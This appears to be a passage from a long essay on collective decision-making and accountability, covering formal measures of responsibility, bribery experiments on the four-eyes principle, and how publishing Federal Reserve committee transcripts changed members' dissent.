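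The clemency case is a gap only if responsibility requires the power to have prevented the outcome. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi 2023), the source of Jiang and Naumov's example, adds a second kind of responsibility, for "seeing to it" that something happens. Its example is a real petition in Montana by Barry Beach, who was serving 100 years without parole for murder. A person sees to an outcome if they had the power to secure it from the start, kept that power throughout, and took the step that removed the last alternative. A board that refuses clemency meets all of these conditions, so it is responsible for keeping the prisoner in prison. This seems right, because the board's one job in the case was to decide the petition, and it chose to refuse.

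Shi's definition still doesn't fill every gap. When A and B approve the harmful action under the two-of-three rule, neither definition makes anyone responsible. B takes the step that settles it, but B could not have guaranteed approval from the start, because A and C might both have refused.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under Naumov and Tao's definition, a person is either responsible or not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1. A person's degree of responsibility is 0 if their act was not a cause of the outcome, and otherwise 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act pivotal.

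If a candidate wins a majority vote 11–0, no single voter is pivotal. Five voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, for each remaining supporter to become pivotal, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, k is 0 and each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. Under a unanimity rule, every approver has a degree of 1, however many there are, because any one refusal would have blocked approval.

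The table's middle columns apply Naumov and Tao's definition to the three officials, and the last column applies Chockler and Halpern's, assuming that no official's vote influenced another's.

| Rule, and votes of A, B and C | Responsible if they vote in turn | Responsible if they vote secretly at once | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three approvals needed: yes, yes, yes | A, B and C | A, B and C | 1 each |
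| Two needed: yes, yes, yes | Nobody | Nobody | 1/2 each |
| Two needed: yes, yes, no | Nobody | Nobody | A and B 1, C 0 |
| Two needed: no, yes, yes | B and C | Nobody | B and C 1, A 0 |
| Two needed: yes, no, yes | C | Nobody | A and C 1, B 0 |

The graded measure gives more intuitive results for the two-of-three rule. It assigns some blame to everyone who voted for the action, and equal blame to A and C when the action passed on their two approvals.

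*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities. They need not add up to 1. When three officials act under a unanimity rule, each has a degree of 1, for a total of 3. On this measure, adding another official with a veto does not reduce the others' responsibility, whereas Hamilton assumed that people who share a decision also divide the censure.

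Other measures do divide responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bases its method on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each person adds to a group across every order in which its members could join. If three officials all approve an action, a simple Shapley calculation assigns each of them a third of the responsibility, whether the rule requires two approvals or three. Such shares are useful for dividing damages, but less suitable for deciding whether an official failed in a duty, because one official's failure to read the file is no smaller when two colleagues also failed to read it.

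Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

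Suppose C, before a secret two-of-three vote, thinks it 80% likely that both colleagues will approve and 20% likely that exactly one will. If the action is certainly harmful, C's blame for approving it is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6. If C had good reason to think that only one such request in ten was harmful, C's blame falls to 0.06. But Chockler and Halpern suggest that what a person should have believed may matter more than what they did believe. If C should have known that half of such requests were harmful, C's blame is 0.3, which expresses in numbers Thompson's rule that negligent ignorance is no excuse.

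The numbers are less precise than they look, because somebody has to supply the probabilities. Chockler and Halpern also say that their definitions leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had, both of which matter to moral judgement.

### Doubts about the gap

Some philosophers doubt that group decisions often leave nobody responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call such conclusions "too quick" and apply a weaker test, which does not require that a person could have stopped the outcome. A person is responsible if they chose freely, their act contributed to the outcome, and they had a reasonable alternative with a better chance of not contributing.

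Suppose, for example, that two snipers both shoot a victim, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first sniper could not have saved the victim, so he would not be responsible under Naumov and Tao's definition. Braham and van Hees hold him responsible because he could have chosen not to take part in the killing. To decide who contributed, they use a version of the test that Thompson took from Hart and Honoré, which counts every approval as a contribution, even when there were more than needed.

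On this test, everyone who approved the harmful action in a secret two-of-three vote is responsible, provided that refusing was a reasonable option. The two officials who settle the matter by approving it in turn are responsible too. The gap in those cases comes from counting people as responsible only if they could have blocked the action alone. Braham and van Hees's test seems better for judging officials because, as with Thompson's, they can't excuse themselves by saying that colleagues might have approved the action anyway.

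Their test leaves some gaps in responsibility. The philosopher Philip Pettit described three workers deciding whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote separately on whether there is a serious danger, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker votes no on a different question and yes on the other two, so each opposes the purchase. But every question gets two yes votes, so under the group's rules the purchase goes ahead. Pettit concluded that none of the three was responsible.

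Braham and van Hees reply that the workers' responsibility depends on whether they could reasonably have voted against their own beliefs. If so, all three are responsible, because each could have answered no to everything. If not, Pettit is right. They admit that tactical voting is harder to expect from experts a committee has chosen to judge facts. An agency could create the same problem by asking three reviewers whether an AI system is accurate, whether its use is lawful and whether that use is proportionate, and deciding each question by majority. It might then approve a request that all three reviewers would have rejected. A final vote on the request as a whole would prevent this.

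In later work, Braham and van Hees argue that gaps in responsibility are unlikely in formal committees but easier to find elsewhere, such as when two friends guess wrongly where to meet. They also prove that unless one person is a dictator, a procedure must allow either gaps or fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. They prefer fragmentation to letting culpable managers escape blame after a disaster. But fragmentation requires people assigning blame to compare different contributions, and anyone wanting to avoid blame can dispute the comparison.

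### Does sharing responsibility hide it?

Naumov and Tao's theorem concerns situations in which the moves are known and several people are responsible anyway. It therefore doesn't show that diffusion obscures individual accountability, although they describe it that way. When three officials approve a harmful action under a unanimity rule and their votes are on record, investigators know who could have stopped it. Hamilton's main complaint, by contrast, was that the public could not find out who had done what.

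Jiang and Naumov consider the objection that having more people to blame means more accountability. They answer that diffusion of responsibility often leads to a "circle of blame", in which each party points to another, and to the bystander effect, in which everyone leaves it to others to step in. These are claims about how people behave, so a mathematical proof can't settle them. They need evidence from experiments, including experiments on what officials do when their own refusal would not stop an action.

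Naumov has since presented shared responsibility as a safeguard. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) say that a procedure has "peer k-oversight" if every harmful outcome has at least k people or AI agents responsible for it. They use essentially the same definition of responsibility as the diffusion theorem, so each responsible party could have prevented the harm alone. With two-oversight, a single rogue agent cannot cause harm unless another agent fails to use its power to prevent it. With three-oversight, two colluding agents cannot cause harm unless a third fails to use its power to prevent it.

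A unanimity rule for three officials provides three-oversight against harmful actions. A two-of-three rule provides none, because two early approvals leave nobody responsible. Mohsen and Naumov also prove that if control can be distributed so that k agents are responsible for every harm, then k agents are enough. An agency that wants two people to be responsible for every wrongful approval therefore needs only two officials, each with a veto. Additional reviewers without a veto might notice errors, but they would not be needed to make two people responsible.

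The mathematics is better read as showing that a unanimity rule gives investigators more people to hold to account when an approved action does harm. Hidden blame is a greater worry under quorum rules, especially when votes are secret. But under unanimity, three people who are each fully responsible can still accuse one another, and a superior may be reluctant to punish all three. By the same definition, a unanimity rule also leaves no one responsible for harmful refusals, which matters if the state is slow to act on a real threat.

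These theorems don't require the deciders to be human. If police may watch only people whom a program has flagged, and an officer must approve each name, the program and the officer both count as responsible for a wrongful case. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, the responsibility of artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. If the officer may instead add or reject any name, whatever the program's output, the officer is a dictator and the only one responsible. An agency could therefore place all the formal responsibility on one officer just by describing the program's output as advice.

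That would be unfair to an officer who cannot check the output. Naumov and Tao's companion paper describes a similar problem, in which Alice hides the lengths of two straws and Bob draws the short one. Bob could have avoided it by drawing the other straw, but he didn't know which was which, so they argue that he should not count as responsible. They therefore add the requirement that a person knew how to prevent the outcome. An officer who sees only a name and a score could avoid watching innocent people by rejecting every name, but then every dangerous person would also go unwatched. An officer who aims to avoid both errors is in Bob's position, because one of the two choices is right and nothing on the screen shows which.

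## Bribery experiments with one official and with two

The four-eyes principle is the administrative rule that at least two people must take part in a decision or transaction. Many countries rely on it to reduce corruption, on the reasoning that two officials are harder to bribe than one. If each official would go along with 25% of bribes, and the two decided independently, both would go along with only about 6%. Economists have tested this reasoning in experiments where volunteers play bribers and officials. In two of the three experiments that compared individuals with pairs or groups, people were more corrupt together than alone, partly because they did not decide independently.

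### One official or two

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found no earlier evidence that the principle worked, and tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich. In each round, a briber has 12 units of play money, worth 5 euro cents each, and can send some to an official. The experimenter triples the amount sent, on the assumption that money matters more to a poor official than to a wealthy client. An official who rejects the bribe keeps only the amount originally sent, and the rest goes to the public. An official who accepts keeps the full tripled amount and then decides whether to do the briber a favour.

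The favour gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. The official's cost represented the risk of punishment or the trouble of hiding the deal. If the briber paid 5 units and the official granted the favour, each finished the round with 23 units. The public's loss fell on four other participants chosen at random or, in some sessions, reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders.

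An official who cared only about the money from the current round would take the bribe and do nothing in return. But the same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who returned the favour could hope for more bribes.

When two officials decided jointly, they first chose separately. If they disagreed, they learned each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange typed messages for one minute. If they could not agree after that, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could veto the corrupt deal.

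| Who decided | What each official got from a bribe of 6 | Average bribe | Corrupt deals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, facing one briber | 18 | 3.18 | 25% |
| One official, in a group with two bribers and two officials | 18 | 3.16 | 25% |
| Two officials jointly, each paid in full | 18 | 3.58 | 47% |
| Two officials jointly, splitting the bribe | 9 | 4.15 | 42% |

When two officials each received the full bribe, they had the same personal incentives as a lone official, so the rise in corruption from 25% to 47% must come from something about deciding together. Splitting the bribe reduced corruption a little, to 42%, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Bribers also offered more when the officials had to split the money. For policy, the most useful comparison is between the lone official (25%) and two officials splitting a bribe (42%), because a real briber would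 usually have to pay both out of one budget.

The pairs also responded more strongly to the size of the bribe. Schikora's statistical model predicts that a lone official will complete a deal about 15% of the time for a bribe of 2 units and 56% of the time for a bribe of 8. For pairs who split the money, the figures are 7% and 70%. By refusing small bribes and rewarding large ones, the pairs taught the briber to pay more.

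### How pairs talked themselves into it

Either official could veto a deal, but many who refused at first later gave way. Among pairs paid in full, the officials' first choices differed in 51 of 160 transactions, and 37 of those still ended in a corrupt deal. Among pairs who split the bribe, they differed in 93 of 240, and 49 of those did.

These reversals account for the whole difference between pairs and lone officials. Pairs who agreed from the start completed corrupt deals in 24% of transactions when each official received the full bribe and 22% when they split it, close to the lone officials' 25%. If the first choices had been final, adding a second official would have barely changed the rate of corruption.

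Even that is a much smaller drop than the one to 6% that independent decisions would produce. By a rough calculation from the same figures, about 40% of first choices in pairs favoured the deal, so people in pairs were more willing to be corrupt before they knew what their partner had chosen in that round. Some of them may have reached an understanding in earlier rounds.

Twenty-two of the 28 pairs used the chat. Schikora sorted their messages into 132 statements, and 56% of these were about how to get the most money out of the briber. One official wrote, "Let us cooperate, otherwise we won't get any profit in the next period(s)." Others suggested refusing a bribe so that the briber would offer more next time. Only 12% of statements mentioned the harm to other people, and most of those also discussed profit. When someone raised the harm, an argument for profit followed in the same chat more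 than three-quarters of the time, and 82% of those cases ended in a corrupt deal.

The messages show which arguments preceded corrupt deals, but not whether those arguments changed anyone's mind. Some officials may have wanted the money all along and needed only an excuse. Others gave in at the second vote, before any chat. In *Four Essays on Corruption and Cooperation* (2010), the dissertation that includes this experiment, Schikora concludes that the more corrupt official typically prevails despite the other's veto. That conclusion fits the pairs paid in full, but among pairs that split the bribe, the more corrupt official prevailed only 53% of the time.

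### Larger groups, and pairs of bribers

Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared individuals with groups in China and Germany. Their data set, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students, 64% of them women, who took part at Nankai University and the University of Kassel in 2009 and 2010. In the group version, three people shared the role of briber and three that of official. The members of each trio could talk and had to agree on a decision.

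Groups were more corrupt than individuals in both countries, whether they were offering bribes or taking them. The one exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. In Germany, all-female groups were the most honest and all-male groups the most corrupt, while in China mixed groups were more corrupt than single-sex groups. Because the pattern differed between the two universities, this evidence is a poor basis for choosing approvers by sex. The main result is more useful because it extends Schikora's finding to a second country and to groups of three.

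*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested two bribers instead of two officials. Both bribers had to agree before they could pay the official, and they could not communicate. Requiring two bribers made no difference in a single round, but it reduced bribes when people played repeatedly. The closest real equivalent is a company that requires two managers to approve a payment, not a government that requires two officials to approve an action.

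Horten (2018), a student at the University of Passau, suspected that talking explained why these experiments had different results. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, 177 people played five rounds in groups of one firm and two officials, with new partners each round. The firm could offer a bribe of 4 euros in play money, 2 for each official. If both accepted, the firm's money for the round doubled from 6 to 12 and each official's from 2 to 4. If either refused, nobody gained anything. Only some pairs of officials could chat for 30 seconds before choosing.

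| | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Bribes that both officials accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Bribes that both officials rejected | 25% | 38% |
| Bribes on which they disagreed | 50% | 21% |

Without chat, about half of the officials accepted the bribe, and both partners accepted in about a quarter of pairs, as expected if they decided independently. Chatting barely changed how many individuals accepted, but it made partners more likely to make the same choice, so both accepted more often. Communication between approvers can therefore make a second approval less effective, even if neither approver becomes less honest.

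Horten's evidence is limited. Participants earned snacks and drinks rather than money, and the harm to society was that the experimenter tore up a blank sheet of paper for each successful bribe. The experiment also had no version with a lone official, so it is more useful for deciding how two officials should work together than whether to require two. An agency could easily apply it by having each approver record a decision before seeing or discussing the other's.

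### Sharing the guilt

Talk can't be the whole explanation, because in some joint decisions people behave worse than they do alone even when they can't talk to each other. Each person may feel less guilty about a harm when someone else is also responsible for it.

Verbel (2024), in *Easier Together*, looked for this by comparing bribery with embezzlement among 174 students at the University of Nottingham. Three people start with 100 units each, worth £10. In the bribery game, a citizen can offer an official a bribe. If the official accepts, the citizen and the official each gain 20 units and a third person loses 40. In the matching embezzlement game, the official alone can produce the same result, including the citizen's gain. The instructions used the words "bribing" and "embezzling", whereas Schikora's avoided any hint of corruption.

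When deciding as officials, 59% of the students would accept a bribe if offered one, but only 50% would embezzle. Officials could stop the deal by refusing the bribe, so the gap can't be due to a belief that their choice made no difference. Verbel attributes it to shared responsibility, but officials in the bribery game may also have been reluctant to refuse a citizen's request, and the design doesn't rule this out.

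The distribution of the harm mattered about as much as whether the decision was shared. In another embezzlement game, the official again gained 20 units, but two people lost 10 each instead of one person losing 40. In this game, 60% of officials embezzled, although they had nobody to share the guilt with.

In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) separated several motives that the bribery experiments mix together. Groups of three voted on whether to take $1.50 meant for Make-A-Wish, a charity for seriously ill children, and split it equally. The rule required one, two or all three votes to take the money. People were more likely to vote to take it when the rule required more votes, and most likely when it required all three.

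Some of this could be free-riding. If one vote is enough, a member can vote no and still collect 50 cents when somebody else votes yes. Under unanimity, anyone who wants the money has to vote for it. Feess and colleagues therefore asked some members how they would vote given each possible combination of the others' votes, and compared only the cases in which that member's vote would decide the outcome. The number of votes required still affected how members voted.

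Feess and colleagues then replaced the other two members' votes with random ones. The number of votes required now mattered less, which suggests that people feel less guilty when a colleague could also have prevented the harm. But members were still more willing to take the money when their colleagues favoured it, even though the colleagues' opinions no longer affected the outcome. They call this a preference for group consensus. It could affect an official who reads a colleague's approval before deciding, even if the two never discuss the decision.

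Kindness to a partner can also encourage wrongdoing. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had two people decide whether to keep most of a sum or share it equally with a third, and the unfair division required both to agree. Feess and colleagues report that people chose the unfair division more often than when one person decided alone, and point out that each vote for it also earned money for the partner. The same was true of Schikora's pairs, so an official could see giving way to a colleague as a favour.

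### Willing voters and completed wrongs

These experiments mostly measure how willing individuals are to do wrong. A unanimity rule can make everyone more willing and still prevent some harm. Suppose a lone person would take the charity's money 30% of the time. Three people voting independently under a unanimity rule would take it as often only if each were willing 67% of the time.

In Verbel's experiment, 61% of the students would offer a bribe when playing a citizen, and 59% would accept one when playing an official. A randomly matched citizen and official would therefore complete a corrupt deal about 36% of the time, while a lone official would embezzle 50% of the time. Sharing the decision made officials more willing to act corruptly, but requiring two people would still have reduced the number of corrupt acts. Requiring two people did not reduce corruption in Schikora's experiment, where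 the officials could revise their choices and argue.

### When one person's choice is enough

Officials may also go along with something because they expect it to happen anyway. Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, quote Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the losses of the energy company Enron. Fastow said that if he had refused, the company would have found another chief financial officer, but added that this did not excuse him.

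The experimenters tested the excuse on 252 people, mostly students, in Bonn. Each could take €10 and let the experimenters gas a healthy young mouse, or take nothing and save it. Participants read a description of the killing and watched a video of it. Laboratories had bred the mice for research and no longer needed them, so all would have died without the experiment. Participants learned this only afterwards.

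Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% chose money over the mouse's life. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and each group was responsible for eight mice. If even one member chose the money, all eight mice died, but only those who chose it received €10. In the groups, 58.6% of people chose the money, and all the mice died.

The deaths of all the mice are weak evidence that groups changed people's behaviour, because the rule made them almost inevitable. Even if people in groups had been no more willing to kill than people deciding alone, the chance of all eight members of a group refusing would have been less than 1%. The increase in willingness to kill, from 46.0% to 58.6%, is better evidence.

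Participants' beliefs were consistent with the excuse that their own choice would make no difference. Falk and colleagues asked people in the groups how likely it was that all seven others had chosen to save the mice, the only case in which one more refusal would help. Those who thought this less likely were much more likely to take the money. They answered just after choosing, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to justify their choice. Still, 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice would make no difference gave up the €10.

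Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between €10 for oneself and €15 for a charity that supports children with cancer. People again chose the €10 more often in groups, and they became more selfish when they played a second time. In a version where people chose one after another, almost nobody gave up the €10 after learning that someone before them had taken it. Uninvolved people who read the instructions made guesses similar to the participants' own beliefs, which makes it less likely that those beliefs were only excuses.

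In these experiments, one person's yes was enough to kill the mice, which is the reverse of a unanimity rule. The results therefore don't show that requiring every official's approval encourages abuse. They are more relevant to a quorum, where an official may expect enough others to approve, or to an office where a person refused by one official can ask another. Falk and colleagues give the example of a citizen who wants an illegitimate permit and needs only one corrupt official among several.

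In another experiment, *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2022) studied situations closer to a veto, in which the right outcome requires only one person to make a sacrifice, such as helping a stranger in trouble. If most people are moral, one person alone is more likely to produce the right outcome than a group, whose members may leave the sacrifice to each other. If most are immoral, a group does better because it is more likely to include someone who will act. Refusing to sign is a similar sacrifice if it angers a superior. By this reasoning, a second official with a veto would help most in a corrupt office, and could do harm in an honest one if each official relied on the other to object.

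### Whom people punish

Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2015) studied blame after people voted in turn. According to Feess and colleagues, those who were pivotal for a moral transgression were punished more harshly than others.

This matters most for quorum rules. If an abuse needs only two approvals and three officials all approve it, each might expect milder treatment than if the vote had been two to one, although all three would still be responsible under Thompson's test. Under a unanimity rule, they would not have this reason to expect milder treatment, because every approval is needed.

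But people may not blame pivotal participants equally. Verbel asked 45 other students to guess how most of the group would rate each action in the bribery and embezzlement games, and paid them for matching the most common answer. About 76% expected the others to call accepting a bribe "very socially inappropriate", compared with 53% for offering one. The students expected more disapproval of the official even though both acts were necessary for the deal. This fits Thompson's view that holding an office with particular duties can increase a person's responsibility.

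The bribery experiments gave officials little reason to fear blame. Schikora's participants were anonymous, and nobody could report a partner or identify one afterwards. The results therefore describe joint approval when decisions can't be traced to individuals, and they can't show how the same pairs would have behaved if an inspector could have read their chats.

### From students to officials

The stakes in these experiments were small. Schikora's participants earned an average of €14.37 for a session of less than 90 minutes, Verbel's earned about £12, and none of them risked a career or a prison sentence. The results therefore don't show that 25% or 59% of real officials take bribes. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable because similar people faced different rules, but they can also change when the stakes do. Schikora's dissertation cites studies showing that laboratory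 findings on corruption hold outside the laboratory. Those studies support the use of bribery games in general, but they don't show that adding a second official has the same effect in a real office.

Schikora's design was also unusually favourable to collusion. The briber's money automatically went to both officials, who had the same interests and worked together for ten rounds. A real briber may not know who the second official will be and could be arrested for approaching the wrong person. An agency can make collusion harder by choosing the second approver from another office, changing the pairs often and letting either one report the other.

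None of these experiments involved AI, but they are relevant to officials who knowingly misuse an AI system, for example by approving surveillance of a rival in return for a favour. They provide little evidence about honest reviewers who overlook a false match, because the participants knew exactly what harm each choice would do. Officials reviewing AI recommendations also rarely receive money for approving them, though they may share other rewards, such as clearing a backlog or pleasing a superior.

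In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment in real offices, which they ran with the provincial government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. Normally, the accountant general checks the paperwork before approving an officer's spending. For some officers, the experiment limited which documents the accountant general could demand and let the officer spend part of the budget freely, according to VoxDev's *Autonomy – not rules – may be a government's best weapon in the fight against corruption*. The prices that the government paid fell by 9%, with no loss of quality. They should have risen if the checks had mainly been preventing corruption.

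The experiment measured prices rather than bribes, covered only generic goods and left some checks in place. It also tested one official auditing another's paperwork, not two officials deciding together. Still, it shows that a second approval can cost the public more than it saves. Prices fell further where the accountant general tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, so at least some of the cost probably came from delay, Hamilton's other objection to sharing power.

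## The Federal Reserve's rate committee before and after its transcripts were published

The officials in the bribery experiments knew that nobody would trace their choices or messages to them. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Until October 1993, most of its members similarly thought that outsiders would never read what each of them said in meetings. Since then, members have known that the Federal Reserve will publish the transcripts. Economists who compared discussions before and after the change found signs that members prepared more and disagreed less afterward.

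### How the committee decides

The committee has 19 members when every seat is filled: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, including the Chair, and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 vote at each meeting. The voters are the governors, the president of the New York bank and four of the other presidents in rotation. The committee meets eight times a year, mainly to set a target for the interest rate that banks charge each other for overnight loans.

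*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes the meetings under Alan Greenspan, Chair from 1987 to 2006. Members first gave their views of the economy, having prepared in the preceding weeks, and Greenspan said little. He then opened a second discussion by proposing a policy, the others responded, and the committee voted.

A majority of the voting members can adopt a policy, so this is formally a quorum rule, but in practice the Chair gets his way. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) reports that every policy the committee adopted between 1970 and 2008 matched the Chair's proposal, though the proposal generally reflected what most members had said they wanted. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the Chair's preference carries over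 almost one-for-one into the decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Hansen and colleagues liken Greenspan's committee to an advisory body with a single decision-maker. A member who objected alone almost never changed the outcome.

Committee members disagreed more in discussion than in their votes. For *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded who spoke against Greenspan's proposals. In her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement about the interest rate 11.8% of the time but cast dissenting votes only 7.5% of the time. Meade suggests that they saved dissenting votes for large disagreements, perhaps because many dissents would weaken the institution or because the Chair had to defend the policy before Congress. She notes a wider gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was about 40% in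 the justices' private votes and 9% in their official decisions.

### What members learned in 1993

Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but first they typed a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy. In 1993, Congressman Henry B. Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be less secretive. Most members learned about the transcripts on a conference call on 15 October that year, while preparing for a congressional hearing. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

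Greenspan had opposed publishing the transcripts. He told Congress that members could not test half-formed ideas if they had to worry about the public reading them, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Members neither chose nor expected the change, and the old transcripts recorded years of discussion that they had thought was private. The committee already published its votes. The transcripts added the arguments and doubts behind those votes, which are much of what someone would need to apply Thompson's test of who knew what.

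### Fewer members disagreed

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared what members said before and after the change at 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. They found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the Chair. Their 2004 working paper reports this for both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's indication of its likely next move.

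*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) counts the disagreements in Meade's data. It leaves out 1993 because members' expectations that year are unclear. Each period in the table covers 32 meetings.

| Voting members only | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced disagreements | 48 | 27 |
| Voiced disagreements by governors | 17 | 5 |
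| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Voiced disagreement, then voted with the Chair | 27 | 16 |

Voiced disagreement fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%. Easier decisions probably don't explain the fall, since the committee changed the interest rate ten times in the second period and only five times in the first. But other things changed too, including the governors, as President Clinton appointed more academic economists. Dissenting votes also fell, which is hard to explain by the transcripts alone because the votes were already public.

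Governors continued to dissent rarely through 2013. Based on figures in Calomiris (2020), they cast 204 of the 373 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, but only four of the 76 between 1994 and 2013.

Iaryczower and colleagues studied 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. After publication began, the rate at which governors disagreed with the Chair fell by about 10 percentage points, from 29%, while the Reserve Bank presidents' rate fell by about 4 points. Comparing the two groups helps rule out causes that affected everyone equally, such as the state of the economy. But it can't measure the whole effect of publication, because the presidents' words became public too.

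### Meetings before the meeting

Swank and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement moved into unrecorded conversations before the meetings. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an interest rate was right, even years later, so they judge the committee partly by whether its members agree. Able experts who study the same evidence should mostly agree, and an open split suggests that somebody is wrong. Members of a closed committee can argue freely in the meeting and then present a united front. If a transcript will expose their disagreement, they have a reason to argue before the meeting instead.

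Greenspan had predicted this. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later wrote that Greenspan used to visit each governor before a meeting to say which policy he was leaning towards. Greenspan later did this at the governors' Monday meeting instead, and Meyer found the discussion there more of a real exchange of ideas than the prepared speeches at the next day's committee meeting. The regional presidents did not attend on Mondays. This would explain why governors in particular stopped disagreeing on the record, but Meyer joined after 1993, so he couldn't say whether the practice began because of the transcripts.

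If members have their real argument before the meeting, a verbatim record can mislead the people who rely on it. They see every member speak in favour and may never learn that two of them objected the day before. Similarly, the minutes of New York's Council of Appointment could not capture bargains that councillors made elsewhere.

Secrecy can distort decisions too. In Swank and colleagues' model, three sceptical experts should change a policy only if all three find the evidence convincing. The public sees the decision but not the discussion, so it assumes that the experts agreed on any change, which makes them look competent. If they care enough about looking competent, they will sometimes make the change when only two are convinced.

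### Preparation and conformity

Publication could improve a discussion as well as stifle it, and Hansen and colleagues set out to measure both effects, which they call discipline and conformity. Discipline is the extra effort people make when others will be able to judge their work. Conformity is the tendency of people who doubt their own ability to repeat what their colleagues say, so that they won't be the only one who was wrong. The paper quotes Lawrence Roos, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, who said that a young, career-minded president with a family "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

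Both effects should be strongest among newcomers, because a veteran's reputation is already settled. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared less experienced members with more experienced ones, before and after November 1993. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole committee equally. The study covers eight years and the 19 members who were serving when the change happened. The researchers counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a computer program to sort the language into 40 topics.

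| | Average change for all members | Extra change for a newcomer, compared with someone with 20 more years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted when discussing the economy | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers quoted when discussing policy | +45% | +78% |
| Statements made when discussing policy | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked when discussing policy | −29% | −52% |

The middle column is less reliable than the last. After 1993 the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short remarks. This affects the last column less because the Fed edited newcomers' and veterans' remarks alike.

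The newcomers seem to have prepared more for meetings. Relative to veterans, they cited more data and raised a wider range of topics than before when discussing the economy. In the policy discussion, after Greenspan had stated his position, they spoke less often and kept to a narrower range of topics. Hansen and colleagues also used each member's choice of topics to estimate how likely that member was to agree with Greenspan. This probability rose by 3.5% for newcomers relative to veterans.

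The evidence that newcomers dissented less is fairly weak. When Hansen and colleagues replaced their estimate with Meade and Stasavage's direct record of who disagreed, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans. The fall in questions and statements is better evidence that newcomers withdrew from the argument. As a check, Hansen and colleagues tested a false date for the change, October 1990, and found almost no significant effects. Yet the estimated effect on numbers quoted about the economy was nearly as large for the false date as for the real one, though too imprecise to be significant.

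To compare discipline with conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured influence by whether the topics one member raised later appeared in what others said. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans, depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, but add that this doesn't prove monetary policy improved.

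Their conclusion is reasonable for a committee whose main job is to pool information, but less reassuring for a panel that exists to stop improper actions. A member who brings better data can change what colleagues discuss without becoming more willing to oppose them.

### Was the lost disagreement worth having?

Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that members were more likely overall to make a correct recommendation when they expected publication, with better advice in recessions outweighing worse advice in booms. In their account, members who wanted to seem competent and unbiased suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates. If so, some of the disagreement that disappeared was bias, and losing it did not harm the committee's decisions.

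This finding depends heavily on a statistical model. Nobody knows for certain what the right interest rate was at each meeting, so the model estimates it from economic forecasts and members' recommendations. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that every lost dissent would have guarded against a bad decision.

The presidents also responded more to unemployment in their own regions once they expected publication, and those from regions with unusually high unemployment leaned further towards lower rates. One plausible reason is that they now had a local audience to consider, which suggests the effect of a record depends on who officials expect will read it.

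### What a group adds

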